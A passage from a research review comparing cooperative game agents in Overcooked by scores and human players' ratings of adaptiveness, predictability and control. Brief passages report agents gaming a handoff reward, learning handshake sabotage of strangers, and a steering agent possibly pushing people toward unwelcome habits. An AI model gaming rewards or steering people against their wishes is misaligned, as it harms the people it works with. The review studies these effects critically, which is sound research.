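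E3T's training may have encouraged it to hold its course. Its training partner acted at random about half the time, so the partner's time was usually worth less than its own. CEC trained with an equally capable copy of itself, so it did not have this incentive.

If this account is right, the gap in score between E3T and CEC should be largest with weak players and should shrink or disappear with skilled ones, whose strategies are worth following. Players should also spend more time waiting when paired with E3T than with CEC. Jha and colleagues do not divide the results by skill or report waiting times, so both predictions are untested. The collision counts support the idea that CEC made way for people, but they do not show that this lowered the score. A collision wastes both cooks' time, so avoiding one should raise the score unless the detour takes longer than the collision would have.

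There are several other possible explanations for the difference between the two agents:

- **Practice in the test kitchen.** CEC may have scored lower simply because it was working in an unfamiliar room. Fine-tuned CEC provides a partial check, since it had practised there and still combined a lower score than E3T with better ratings. But it had only a thirtieth as much practice in that kitchen as E3T, so the comparison is still unequal.
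- **Less activity.** An agent that takes fewer trips, or keeps to a quieter part of the kitchen, will have fewer collisions and may also make less soup. Collisions per trip would be more informative than the total.
- **Consistency.** Players rated CEC the most consistent agent. They may have avoided collisions because they could tell where it was going, in which case some of the credit belongs to the players.
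- **The questions.** None of the seven concerned the number of soups, and none asked players to choose a partner for another round.

Payment may also have affected which partner people preferred. Strouse and colleagues paid their players ten cents for each soup. Jha and colleagues report paying at least the minimum wage and mention no bonus for the score. Their players might have chosen E3T if their pay had depended on the score.

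Training E3T across many kitchens too would separate the effect of practice in the kitchen from that of the training method. Jha and colleagues tried this in simulation, but the resulting agent was too weak for a fair comparison. It averaged 28 points across the five standard kitchens when paired with other agents trained the same way, while CEC averaged 131. They attribute the low score to the extra noise from random partners and think the combination would need a larger network and more training.

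The study therefore shows that players can rate one agent above another that scores at least as well. It does not show that they liked CEC because it gave way to them, or that giving way lowered its score.

### The highest score and the best ratings together

In a later study, one agent came out ahead on both measures. Zhang and colleagues tested Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), which varies both the kitchen and the partner during training. Their 73 players were aged 19 to 72, with a median age of 28.5. They randomly assigned each player to Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring, and each played one 200-step round with each of six agents: CECP, CEC, FCP, MEP, CoMeDi and PACE. CoMeDi trains with a pool of partners chosen for their incompatible habits, and PACE receives an extra reward for identifying what kind of partner it has.

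CECP had a significantly higher average score than each of the other five. Players also rated it more likely to adapt to them, less frustrating, and less likely to get in the way. Zhang and colleagues highlight these three of the seven statements and make no similar claim about enjoyment or overall coordination. The evidence that CECP caused less trouble is therefore stronger than the evidence that players enjoyed playing with it more.

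E3T was not among the six agents in the study, so the results cannot confirm that E3T scores higher than CEC or show whether CECP would beat E3T. They do show that an agent can make way for people and still score well. Like CEC, CECP had never trained in the test kitchens, yet it outscored four agents that had. A good enough agent can therefore overcome the disadvantage of an unfamiliar kitchen, though that disadvantage may still have hurt CEC in the earlier study.

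Zhang and colleagues also found evidence that adjusting to a weak partner can protect the score. In one situation in Coordination Ring, CECP is holding an onion, the upper pot contains two and the nearer pot, on the right, contains one. With a well-trained partner, CECP tends to put its onion in the right-hand pot, apparently because it predicts that the partner will bring another. With a poorly trained partner, it is more likely to complete the soup in the upper pot, so that at least one starts cooking. In Cramped Room, it tends to move away from a beginner standing beside it.

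These examples come from games between agents, where the researchers could control the partner's level of training. To check for a more general effect, they compared CECP's choices in the same kitchen situations with partners at early, middle and late stages of training. In all five kitchens, its choices depended on the partner's stage more than they would by chance. When CECP played with people, its internal estimate of a player's skill also loosely matched the Overcooked experience the player had reported before the game.

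"Adapting to the player" can mean different things. An agent that copies a player's inefficient route will lose soups, but one that responds to a slow player by finishing the urgent job itself may save them. Players could reasonably call both agents adaptive. Jha and colleagues' explanation for CEC depends on the first kind of adaptation, while CECP's behaviour in Coordination Ring is an example of the second.

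### Partners that fail and partners that work

Scores and players' opinions agree most reliably when a partner barely works. Jha and colleagues' study included self-play and FCP agents that were trained in one kitchen and tested in another. These agents could not cope with the change, and players consistently rated them the most frustrating. A partner that stands in the corridor without cooking delivers no soup and blocks a player who is trying to, so the score and the ratings reflect the same problem.

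Once every partner can do the job, score differences predict players' preferences less reliably. Players preferred BCP to population play although they delivered about the same number of soups with each. In the MESH study, players had no clear preference for the higher scorer in Cramped Room, and they preferred the baseline in Coordination Ring although the scores were similar. Scores may also differ little between partners in easy kitchens. Li and colleagues found comparably high scores with four different population-trained agents in Cramped Room.

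The Bradley–Terry model can be extended to show why the size of the difference matters. Suppose that the utility gap between partners $i$ and $j$ has two parts:

$$u_i-u_j=\beta(s_i-s_j)+(q_i-q_j)$$

Here $s$ is the number of soups the player made with each partner, $\beta$ is how much the player values one more soup, and $q$ covers everything else that makes the partner pleasant or unpleasant. If preference depended only on the score, $q$ would be the same for every partner.

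In an invented example, $\beta$ is 1 and the less productive partner has an advantage of 1.2 in $q$. If the more productive partner makes one more soup than the other, the utility gap is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, and 45% of players will choose the more productive partner. If it makes three more, the gap is 3 − 1.2 = 1.8, and 86% will choose it. Players care equally in both cases about how a partner behaves, but in the second the difference in soups outweighs that preference. A study that compares a good agent with a very poor one could therefore find near-perfect agreement between score and preference, even among players who care a great deal about a partner's behavior.

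The data from the FCP study could be used to estimate these quantities. Each of the 114 players made ten choices, giving 1,140 comparisons, each made straight after two rounds with known scores. However, the published analysis of preferences uses only the agent's identity as a predictor. Adding the difference in soups would show whether players still favoured BCP over population play after accounting for their scores with each. $\beta$ would still need careful interpretation, because collisions both reduce the number of soups and annoy the player, so part of the apparent value of a soup may be relief at not being blocked.

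Whether partners work or fail does not fully explain when preference follows the score. Players rejected the reduced version of FCP less firmly than its poor score would suggest. They also preferred the higher-scoring PIP and CECP, even though the competing agents were all serious attempts at a good partner. When all the partners work, players can therefore prefer the higher scorer or not, and nobody has yet measured how many more soups an agent must deliver before players reliably prefer it.

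Similar evidence comes from the cooperative card game Hanabi. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports that, among 241 players, some measures of the agent's own behaviour predicted preference better than the final score did.

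## Adaptiveness: partners that yield, learn or steer

Players rated CEC the most adaptive agent in one study and said much the same of CECP in another, but such ratings do not show what an agent did to earn them. In the cooking game, "adaptive" can describe at least four kinds of behaviour:

| Behaviour | Kitchen example | Who adjusts |
|---|---|---|
| Yielding | The cooks meet in a corridor. The agent steps back and lets the player through | The agent, for a moment |
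| Inferring a goal | The player picks up a dish while a soup is cooking. The agent leaves that soup to the player and starts on the other pot | The agent, for one job |
| Learning habits | The player has left onions on the central counter for several rounds. The agent now waits on the far side to collect them | The agent, for as long as the habit lasts |
| Steering | The player carries every onion the long way round. The agent stands ready across the counter, so that passing onions becomes the easier option | The player |

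An agent can yield if it knows little more than where the two cooks are. It needs a memory of the player's past actions to learn their habits, and steering also requires some information about which ways of sharing the work score well. These behaviours can conflict. For example, an agent steering traffic clockwise around a ring-shaped corridor might not step back for a player coming the other way.

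### Making way

An agent can learn to make way before it meets the player if its training partners take enough different routes. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) produces such partners by taking points away whenever they enter a "blocked" state, such as a particular square. A partner still has to make soup, so it finds a detour. If it has to avoid one side of a ring-shaped corridor, for example, it may go back the way it came and meet the other cook head-on.

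The final agent practises with these partners and with copies of itself, without knowing which states are off limits. Some blocks, such as one on picking up a dish, would make a partner useless, so Kang and colleagues estimate how much each block reduces value, $\Delta V$, and choose blocks with probability proportional to $e^{-\beta\Delta V}$. $\beta$ rises from 0 to 1 during training, so early choices are nearly random. By the end, a block that reduces value by two units more than another is about one-seventh as likely to be chosen.

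They report that the resulting agent coordinates well with people. Like E3T, it also learns to predict its partner's next action, so it does more than avoid collisions. But it can handle an unusual route without learning anything about the person taking it.

### Inferring what the player wants

In most versions of the cooking game, the agent knows the recipe and only has to work out which job the player is doing. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues had already studied a harder problem in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), where only the human knows what the team should cook. The meal is either a sandwich, which takes two units of bread and one of meat, or tomato soup, which takes one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. At each step, the human and the robot can each prepare one unit of any ingredient or do nothing. Both receive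 1 point for making the meal the human wants and 0 otherwise, but the human cannot tell the robot which meal that is.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that the human starts with a random item from the chosen recipe. Someone who wants a sandwich will start with bread two times in three, and someone who wants soup will do so one time in four. If the robot thought the recipes equally likely and then saw the human prepare bread, it should put the chance of a sandwich at

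$$\frac{2/3}{2/3+1/4}\approx 0.73$$

A person who wants soup can make that clear, though, by starting with tomatoes, which only the soup needs. If the robot expects this, it can be much more confident that a person who starts with bread wants a sandwich. In the solutions Malik and colleagues computed, the human adapted to the robot too, sometimes choosing an action that was worse for the meal but a better signal, which helped the robot learn faster.

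Earlier methods could solve only very small problems of this kind because they considered every rule the human might use to choose an action based on the recipe they want. With four actions and two recipes, there are 4² = 16 such rules, and pairing each with the robot's four actions makes 64 combinations at every step. Malik and colleagues instead work out the human's best response to each robot plan, so they need to search only the robot's four actions. Their method also allows for people who make mistakes, as long as they choose better actions more often than worse ones.

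There is some evidence that people appreciate goal inference. In Liu and colleagues' 2016 comparison of three robots, it improved both the team's performance and people's perception of that performance. But people may value being understood more when their partner doesn't know their goal than when both cooks already know they are making onion soup.

### Matching the player's way of working

CoMeDi, TALENTS and CooT are all designed to fit in with a player's way of working, and they differ most clearly in how much past play they store. CoMeDi stores none, TALENTS stores the current game, and CooT stores the last five rounds.

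#### CoMeDi

Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, assume that a pair of cooks settles on a convention, such as who fetches onions and which way round they walk. Their method, CoMeDi, first trains a pool of agents with different conventions. Each new pair is trained to score well together but badly with agents already in the pool, because two agents that can swap partners without scoring lower are probably using the same convention.

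This objective has an unwanted side effect, since the agents can learn to sabotage strangers. One agent might put a dish in an odd place at the start of the round and cook normally only if its partner responds with the right move. Sarkar and colleagues call this a handshake. To prevent it, they start some training games from situations created by a mixture of old and new partners, then reward the new pair for making soup from there. With $S$ again as the expected score, each new policy $\pi$ maximises

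$$S(\pi,\pi)-\alpha S(\pi,\pi^*)+\beta S_M(\pi,\pi^*)$$

where $\pi^*$ is the most compatible existing policy, $S_M$ is the score in the mixed games, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. An agent that sabotages the game after a failed handshake now loses points in the mixed games.

The agent that plays with people learns to imitate eight of these conventions. It has no memory of the player, so it can match their habits only by responding to the current state of the kitchen. Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge that it can abandon a routine it has established with someone. In Cramped Room, it sometimes picked up an onion, leaving the player to fetch a dish, and stood holding the onion if the player did not.

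Twenty-five people played two 40-second rounds with each of four agents in Cramped Room and then in Coordination Ring. The agents were CoMeDi, XP (CoMeDi without the mixed games), ADAP (trained with a pool whose members choose different actions) and ordinary self-play. In Cramped Room, players made an average of 4.72 soups a round with CoMeDi, 4.28 with XP, 3.36 with ADAP and 3.68 with self-play. In Coordination Ring, the averages were 3.68, 2.48, 2.24 and 2.08, in the same order. CoMeDi's lead was significant in both kitchens.

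Players also rated eight statements on a seven-point scale, including that the AI "followed my lead", that it frequently blocked their progress, and that they would like to work with it again. CoMeDi had the best average on all eight in Coordination Ring. One player wrote that it "adapted to my moves like he can see into the future". Another noticed its lack of memory and complained that players sometimes get into a flow "which the AI breaks after a while".

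#### TALENTS

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduces TALENTS, an agent that updates its estimate of the player's strategy during a game. A neural network first learns to summarise recordings of simulated cooks as a few numbers that help predict what each cook will do next. A clustering program then sorts these summaries into groups, each representing one strategy. The agent trains with generated partners from every group and is told which group each partner comes from.

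With a new player, the agent has to work out the group for itself. Every group $c$ has a weight $w_c$, and the agent plays as if the group with the largest weight were correct. After each action $a$ by the player, it updates the weights in two steps:

$$\tilde w_c\propto w_c\,p_c(a)^{\eta},\qquad w_c^{\text{new}}=(1-\alpha)\tilde w_c+\frac{\alpha}{K}$$

Here $p_c(a)$ is the probability that group $c$ gave to the action, $K$ is the number of groups, and the $\tilde w_c$ add up to 1. The update gives more weight to groups that predicted the action well, then divides a fraction $\alpha$ of the total weight equally among all groups. Li, Shi and colleagues set $\eta$ to 0.2 and $\alpha$ to 0.4.

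Suppose two groups have weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and the player suddenly changes strategy. If the first group gives each new action a probability of 40% and the second gives it 90%, the second group takes the lead after two actions. The sharing step makes this quick recovery possible. Without it, a group that had predicted badly for a minute could have almost no weight left and might need about as long to catch up. In simulated games where the partner changed halfway through, a version without sharing failed to update its guess and scored less in the second half.

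The user study had 119 participants, who played a harder version of the game with two recipes, order timers and bonuses for fast delivery. Each played one four-minute game with each of three agents, all in the same kitchen. The two comparison agents were GAMMA and a "best response" agent trained directly with a pool of simulated partners. Neither keeps an explicit, changing estimate of the player's strategy. The researchers slowed all the agents to human speed.

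Players scored significantly higher with TALENTS than with either alternative. They also rated workload, fluency, trust, coordination and satisfaction on seven-point scales. Li, Shi and colleagues say the ratings generally favoured TALENTS, but give test statistics only for fluency ($p$ = 0.02) and trust ($p$ = 0.04). On both, they report a significant lead over the best-response agent but not over GAMMA. They excluded inactive players and people who failed attention checks. Judging by the degrees of freedom in their tests, this left about 86 players for the scores and 64 for the ratings. The smaller sample may explain why the lead over GAMMA was clear in the scores but not in the ratings.

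#### CooT

*CooT* describes an agent that learns from complete rounds. Its training data come from 36 simulated partners with hidden preferences of the kind used in HSP, each paired with an agent trained to play with it. The CooT agent is given recordings of five rounds by one such pair and has to predict what the specialised agent would do in a kitchen situation drawn separately from the data. Because the situation does not simply continue the recordings, the CooT agent has to use them to work out what sort of partner it has.

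It starts with an empty memory for each new player. After each round, it stores the recording, and once it has five, each new one replaces the oldest. The neural network never changes. Remembering seven rounds instead of five lowered the average score with simulated partners in Coordination Ring from 41.1 points to 36.0, perhaps because the older rounds were out of date.

In the same kitchen, CooT averaged 29.6 points in its first round with a simulated partner and 39.6 over the first five, or about 42 for rounds two to five. In Counter Circuit it averaged 21.3 in the first round and 21.1 over the first five, so a few rounds of memory brought no visible gain. When a partner's preferences changed suddenly, CooT took one to six rounds to recover.

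In the human study, 36 people played Coordination Ring with four agents in random order, completing eight consecutive rounds of 200 steps with each. The three alternatives were MEP, HSP and a behaviour cloning agent (BC), which in this study imitated the specialised agents rather than people. Players rated and commented on each agent after its eight rounds and ranked all four. The researchers used a language model to find comments that were negative or mentioned adaptation, then checked the results by hand.

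| | CooT | MEP | BC | HSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 63.5 | 53.0 | 51.0 | 40.5 |
| Collaboration rating | 4.0 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Adaptivity rating | 3.1 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Players who ranked it best | 18 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Negative comments | 13 | 11 | 19 | 21 |
| Comments that mention adaptation | 9 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

Half the players ranked CooT best, twice the share expected by chance. But it led MEP by only 0.2 in adaptivity, the quality its memory should improve, and by three times as much in collaboration.

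Higher scores did not always come with higher ratings either. Players scored about half a soup more per round with BC than with HSP but gave BC lower ratings for both collaboration and adaptivity. BC and MEP had similar scores, but MEP's collaboration rating was 1.4 higher.

#### The three studies side by side

| | CoMeDi | TALENTS | CooT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about the player | The current state of the kitchen | Actions in the current game | Up to five earlier rounds, plus the current one |
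| Time with each agent in one kitchen | 80 seconds | 4 minutes | About 5 minutes |
| Score | Highest of four agents in both kitchens | Highest of three agents | Highest of four agents |
| Ratings | Best on all eight statements in Coordination Ring | More fluent and trusted than the best-response agent | Highest for collaboration and adaptivity |
| Choice of partner | Most willingness to work with it again | None reported | Ranked best by 18 of 36 |

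All three agents were popular, but this is weak evidence that memory helps. CoMeDi has no memory, and players still gave it the highest rating for following their lead. The three agents also scored higher than their rivals, so players may have rated them as adaptive partly because they made more soup. The rivals differed from study to study, so the table can't be used to rank the three agents.

### Steering the player

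Influence-Based Team Steering (IBTS) is meant to move the whole team towards a better way of working. Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, first train a pool of five teams. Each agent receives points for cooking and a further reward for raising the chance that a teammate makes a useful move. For example, if an agent puts an onion on the counter and this raises a teammate's chance of making such a move within the next four steps from 20% to 60%, the increase of 0.4 counts towards the agent's reward.

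They also tried the simpler approach of rewarding handoffs directly. In Pipeline, a three-agent kitchen where cooks have to pass onions along a chain, the average score was 48 with the handoff reward, 105 with no extra reward and 156 with the influence reward. Some agents passed items back and forth to collect the handoff reward.

Another program then learns to recognise which of the five teams the current game most resembles. If $p_t(m)$ is the resemblance to team $m$ at step $t$ and $S(m)$ is that team's quality on a scale from 0 to 1, the estimated quality of the current game is

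$$Q_t=\sum_m p_t(m)S(m)$$

The final agent's training reward includes half of any increase in $Q$ over the next ten steps. Suppose there are only two teams, and the game has a 70% resemblance to a weak one of quality 0.2 and 30% to a strong one of quality 0.9. $Q$ is then 0.41. If the resemblance shifts to 40% and 60%, $Q$ rises to 0.62 and the agent receives a bonus of about 0.1.

An agent can earn this bonus without changing how its partner plans. The agent's training partners had fixed policies, so they could react to a new situation but could not learn a new plan. The agent might also make the team look stronger by doing more of the work itself. A higher score alone cannot show that IBTS steers people. A study would need to record what players did before and after the agent's moves, for example whether someone who used to carry onions all the way started leaving them on the counter.

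Thirty people took part in the user study. Ten played one-on-one with the AI, and the other 20 formed ten teams of two people and one AI. They played versions of Forced Coordination, Pipeline and Asymmetric Advantages, with MEP, GAMMA and IBTS as partners. Players could not talk, and the game advanced only when everyone had chosen an action.

Four of the twelve planned score comparisons were significant, all in favour of IBTS. Players averaged 251 points with IBTS, 217 with MEP and 174 with GAMMA in the two-cook Pipeline kitchen, and 479, 435 and 423 respectively in three-cook Forced Coordination. In Pipeline, the $p$-value for the comparison between IBTS and GAMMA is the smallest possible with ten people after correction, which implies that all ten scored higher with IBTS.

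After three games with each partner, players rated fluency, trust, satisfaction and the balance of work on five-point scales. Sheng and Paleja say players generally viewed IBTS favourably compared with the other agents, and that its higher game scores did not come with substantially worse ratings. They report no significance tests for the ratings, and the samples are too small to rule out a modest decline. If the difference between each player's ratings of two agents had a standard deviation of 1 point across players, the average difference for ten players would have a margin of error of about 0.7 points. With 20 players it would be nearly 0.5, or more if teammates influenced each other's opinions.

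The questionnaire partly covered who adjusts to whom, with an item on whether players often had to change their own actions to account for their AI teammates. The published ratings combine this item with others, so they do not show whether people felt steered. In the three-cook games, players reported trusting their human teammate more than any of the agents. Sheng and Paleja warn that a steering agent could disrupt coordination between the people on a team, or promote habits that are efficient but unwelcome.

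The slow, turn-based format may have made steering easier to accept. Players had time to consider what the agent was doing, and no agent could rush them or keep them waiting. An agent that insisted on its own plan might be more annoying in a fast game.

### Whether players notice adaptation or just the lack of blocking

Many of the players' comments in these studies are about partners getting in the way. Players in the CoMeDi study complained that ADAP and self-play blocked them, and some players in the CooT study used blocking to explain what they meant by adapting. One wrote that CooT became more adaptive over time and "won't block my way often". Jha and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since CEC had both the highest adaptiveness ratings and the fewest collisions.

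Players can also see learning where there is none. BC has no memory of earlier rounds and assigns its actions the same probabilities whenever the kitchen is in the same state. Yet three of the 36 players credited it with adapting. One said that it "learns very fast", and another thought that by the last round BC had worked out where they liked to leave onions. The players themselves had probably changed. Someone who finds a route that avoids the agent will have a smoother round, and may conclude that the agent has improved.

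Other comments suggest that blocking is only part of the explanation. One player said that CooT sometimes got in the way but seemed to know their playing style. Another praised BC for keeping out of the way and using the central counter but said nothing about adaptation. CooT also received slightly more negative comments than MEP, yet nine players mentioned that it adapted, compared with four for MEP. With so few comments, that difference could easily be chance.

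Comparing TALENTS with GAMMA comes closest to testing adaptation itself, because both learn from generated partners but only TALENTS tracks the player's strategy. TALENTS scored higher than GAMMA but had no reported lead in fluency or trust. However, the two agents also trained differently, and none of the questionnaire's fluency and trust items were about whether the partner adapted. The closest item was about whether the team's fluency improved over time.

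A better test would change CooT's memory while keeping its skill and training the same. Half the time, it would have its last five rounds with the current player in memory, and the rest of the time, five rounds from someone else. Players would not know which version they had. If they rated the version with the right memory as more adaptive, that would be evidence that they notice learning.

Making this comparison only in Coordination Ring would not be enough, because an agent that expects the wrong person may also cause more collisions. Researchers should therefore repeat it in Forced Coordination, where the cooks can't block each other but the agent can still learn a player's habits, such as where they leave onions and when they want a dish. If the difference in ratings appeared in Coordination Ring but vanished in Forced Coordination, players had probably noticed only the blocking. Researchers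 would also need to check that the right memory changed the agent's behaviour in Forced Coordination, since otherwise players would have nothing to notice.

Such a study would have to be larger than most of those described here. If 65% of players preferred the version that remembered them, the study would need about 85 people, each making one forced choice, to have an 80% chance of a significant result. Existing data might allow a partial check, because about a third of the TALENTS players were in a version of Forced Coordination. Their ratings could show whether TALENTS still seemed more fluent when it couldn't get in the way.

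## Predictability and control over the partner

A partner that keeps adjusting to the player can be hard to plan around, because its next move depends partly on what the player has just done. Some players may prefer a consistent partner, which does the same thing whenever the same situation comes up, or one that follows their instructions. Both qualities are different from having clear intentions, which means that the player can tell what the partner is trying to do.

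An agent can be consistent, predictable or controllable without being all three. For example, an agent might fetch a dish whenever a soup has fewer than eight steps left to cook, and an onion otherwise. It is consistent, but a player who has not worked out the rule cannot predict which it will fetch. Another agent might take a different route to the pot every time, even though the onion it carries makes its destination obvious. An agent told to fill the pots might obey but still surprise the player by starting with the farther one.

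### One-way traffic in the COLE study

Li and colleagues found a case where an agent seems to have been rated higher because it was consistent. To test their agent COLE, they recruited 148 students from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and excluded 18 for problems such as incomplete answers or giving zero to everything. Excluding people who gave only zeros could also have removed some who disliked both partners. Of the 130 students who remained, 70 had never played Overcooked and seven considered themselves experts.

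Each student played ten one-minute games, two in each standard kitchen, one with COLE and one with a rival agent. The rival stayed the same throughout and was either self-play, FCP, MEP or PBT (the evolutionary form of population-based training that Carroll and colleagues had tested). The order of the two partners varied, and players could tell them apart only by hat colour. Students earned 50 yuan, plus 5 yuan for each kitchen in which they reached a target score.

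After each game, players rated three statements on a seven-point scale: that they and the agent had good teamwork, that the agent contributed to the team's success, and that they understood its intentions. At the end, they compared their two partners, again on a seven-point scale, with 4 for no preference. Li and colleagues converted these comparisons to a scale on which 1 is the strongest preference for COLE.

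| COLE compared with | Which was more fluent? | Which did you prefer? | Which did you understand better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| PBT | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| FCP | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| MEP | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

COLE did better than every rival on all three questions, but its lead over MEP was the smallest. The figures are average strengths of preference, so 0.68 does not mean that 68% of players chose COLE. Li and colleagues treat 0.5 as neutral but do not explain how they converted the answers. If they divided each answer by seven, a neutral answer would be 0.57, and COLE's lead over MEP in fluency and understanding would almost disappear. They report no significance tests for these comparisons, and only about 32 players played with each rival.

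The ratings after each game varied by kitchen. In Forced Coordination, Counter Circuit and Asymmetric Advantages, COLE had the highest score and the best ratings on all three statements. In Cramped Room, players rated every agent except self-play about equally. In Coordination Ring, MEP's ratings were slightly better than COLE's.

Li and colleagues found from the recordings that MEP always went round the ring counterclockwise, so players could easily fit in with it. COLE changed its route to suit the situation, which could lead to more conflicts. They argue that this fixed route gave players a false impression of MEP's teamwork, because MEP does worse with partners that are less able to adjust. But people who had learned to work around MEP had good reason to say that they understood it and that the teamwork was good, even if it does worse with other partners.

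MEP also scored slightly higher than COLE in this kitchen, so players may have been responding to the higher score, or the fixed route may have improved both the score and the ratings. To test this, researchers could have the same agent keep to one direction with some players and change direction between rounds with others, then compare ratings from rounds with equal scores.

Results from the other kitchens suggest that a partner can be less consistent and still have clear intentions. Li and colleagues describe COLE as less predictable than MEP, yet players in three kitchens found its intentions easier to understand. COLE also scored higher in all three. Players may assume they understand their partner when the team is doing well, but a skilled partner may also be easier to understand. Zhang and colleagues found some evidence for the second explanation when an agent was predicting people.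 Their agent, CECP, predicted people's movements more accurately in games with higher scores, which suggests that better players are more predictable.

### Good and bad habits

Sarkar and colleagues asked players about consistency separately in their study of CoMeDi. One player praised CoMeDi for being "very consistent in everything he did". Another said the self-play agent was consistent, but consistently bad.

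One player went clockwise with XP, the version of CoMeDi without mixed games, throughout their first round and called it "perfect". In the second round, the same agent became a "lazy chef" that would not pick up an onion or a plate. The player had evidently expected the routine to continue.

A partner's fixed habit helps players only if they can find a good way to work with it. Carroll and colleagues' self-play agents also relied on one-way traffic in Coordination Ring, but this led to collisions. Players of the card game Hanabi have preferred a rule-based partner to one that learned by itself, perhaps partly because the rule-based partner's habits were easy to learn and accommodate.

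An agent can be both consistent and adaptive. In Jha and colleagues' study, players rated CEC the best agent for both consistency and adaptation, although Zhang and colleagues reported that CECP did not lead in consistency.

### How Behavior Shaping works

Players can also make a partner more predictable by telling it which jobs to do. McDonald and Gonzalez developed a way to train such a partner, called Behavior Shaping, in *Controllable Complementarity*. It works as follows:

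1. At the start of each training round, the program draws three random numbers, or weights, for the agent. One is for delivering soup, one for putting soup in a dish (plating) and one for putting onions in a pot. About 95% of them fall between −2 and 2.
2. The agent receives these weights as part of its information about the kitchen.
3. Whenever either cook delivers a soup, the agent gets the team reward of 1 point. It also gets the matching weight each time it delivers, plates or adds an onion itself. If the weight is negative, it loses points.
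4. Over 500 million steps of practice, the agent learns how to behave under different combinations of weights.
5. When people play, the weights become settings: 1 is "Encourage", 0 is "Neutral" and −1 is "Discourage".

The agent's reward at each step is therefore

$$r=R+\omega_D D+\omega_P P+\omega_O O$$

where $R$ is the team reward, the $\omega$s are the three weights, and $D$, $P$ and $O$ are each 1 if the agent has just delivered, plated or added an onion, and 0 otherwise. This makes it possible to work out what the agent earns from one soup, depending on who does the work:

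| Who makes the soup | All neutral | Onions encouraged, plating and delivering discouraged | All encouraged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent does everything | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| The agent fills the pot, the player does the rest | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| The player fills the pot, the agent does the rest | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| The player does everything | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With neutral settings, the agent earns the same whoever does the work. With the settings in the middle column, it does best by filling the pots and leaving the rest to the player. When everything is encouraged, it does best by making the whole soup alone, which may not be what the player intended.

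These incentives are strong, since filling a pot earns three times the team reward for the soup. They can also lead the agent to ignore a setting. Suppose it is set to fill pots and not to deliver, but the player leaves a finished soup in the only pot. The agent would lose 1 point overall by plating and delivering the soup, but it could then earn 3 points by refilling the pot.

### The first experiment

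McDonald and Gonzalez first checked whether the agent was a good partner when players could not see or change the settings. They recruited 59 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Each person made ten comparisons, two in each standard kitchen. In each comparison, they played for 45 seconds with the Behavior Shaping agent, with every weight set to 0, and 45 seconds with a self-play agent. The order was random, and afterward they said which agent they preferred.

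The Behavior Shaping agent scored higher and was preferred by most players in four kitchens, all but Forced Coordination. Only the right-hand cook can reach the pots and the serving window there, so changing the weights does not change what the left-hand cook does. The agent always played on the right in this experiment, so its training partners on the left would have lacked variety. McDonald and Gonzalez also suggest that the left-hand cook learned less in training, but people controlled that cook in the experiment, so this could have affected the results only indirectly.

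The result suggests that random weights can partly replace a varied pool of partners. The settings were neutral and hidden, so this was not yet a test of control.

### Hidden, visible and adjustable settings

For the second experiment, McDonald and Gonzalez recruited 116 people, also through Mechanical Turk, and paid them a bonus for every dish they delivered. Each person played in two kitchens and met three versions of the same agent:

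- **Controllable:** the player chose the settings before each round and could see them during play.
- **Fixed:** the program chose the settings at random. The player could see them but not change them.
- **Hidden:** the program chose the settings at random and did not display them.

Onions had one setting, and plating and delivering shared another, so there were nine possible combinations. In the fixed and hidden versions, the program never set both to discourage, because such a partner might do very little. Players had three rounds with each version, then chose one of the three for a tenth round in the same kitchen.

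After each round, players marked how far they agreed that the partner was predictable, effective and enjoyable to work with. McDonald and Gonzalez analysed 2,083 rounds with a regression, which estimates the effect of each version while holding the score constant. For effectiveness, it looks like this:

$$\text{rating}=a_i+0.39F+1.55C+1.25S+\text{adjustments for kitchen and settings}$$

The term $a_i$ allows for players who rate more generously than others. $F$ is 1 for the fixed version and $C$ is 1 for the controllable one. Both are 0 for the hidden version, which serves as the baseline. $S$ is the score. The full results are below, with standard errors in brackets:

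| Effect on the rating | Predictable | Effective | Enjoyable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, compared with hidden | 1.76 (0.25) | 0.39 (0.24) | 0.18 (0.23) |
| Controllable, compared with hidden | 2.09 (0.27) | 1.55 (0.25) | 1.39 (0.25) |
| One more point of score | 0.90 (0.05) | 1.25 (0.05) | 1.23 (0.04) |

When players could see the agent's settings, they found it much more predictable, but not significantly more effective or enjoyable. When they could also choose the settings, they rated it higher on all three than when the settings were hidden. Players therefore seem to have valued being able to control the agent, beyond being able to predict what it would do.

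### What control was worth in dishes

The effect of control is easier to picture if it is expressed in dishes. That is possible only if the units match. Players gave their ratings on a continuous scale, which McDonald and Gonzalez divided into 21 steps. The score is the number of dishes delivered, at 1 point each, and they do not mention rescaling it. Each additional dish therefore went with a rise of 1.25 steps in rated effectiveness, and control went with a rise of 1.55 steps:

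$$\frac{1.55}{1.25}\approx 1.2\text{ dishes}$$

Players rated a controllable partner about as effective as a hidden partner with which they had delivered 1.2 more dishes. Given the standard errors, the true figure could plausibly be between 0.8 and 1.6. The same calculation for enjoyment gives 1.1 dishes.

Some of this may come from seeing the settings, since players with the hidden version could neither see nor change them. Compared with the fixed version, the advantage of control was 1.16 steps for effectiveness and 1.21 for enjoyment, or a little under one dish for each.

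Players gave up nothing by giving ratings, so the ratings are not evidence that they would give up a dish and its bonus to keep control. The effect was also modest in absolute terms, since 1.55 steps is about 8% of the scale, equivalent to 0.3 points on a five-point scale.

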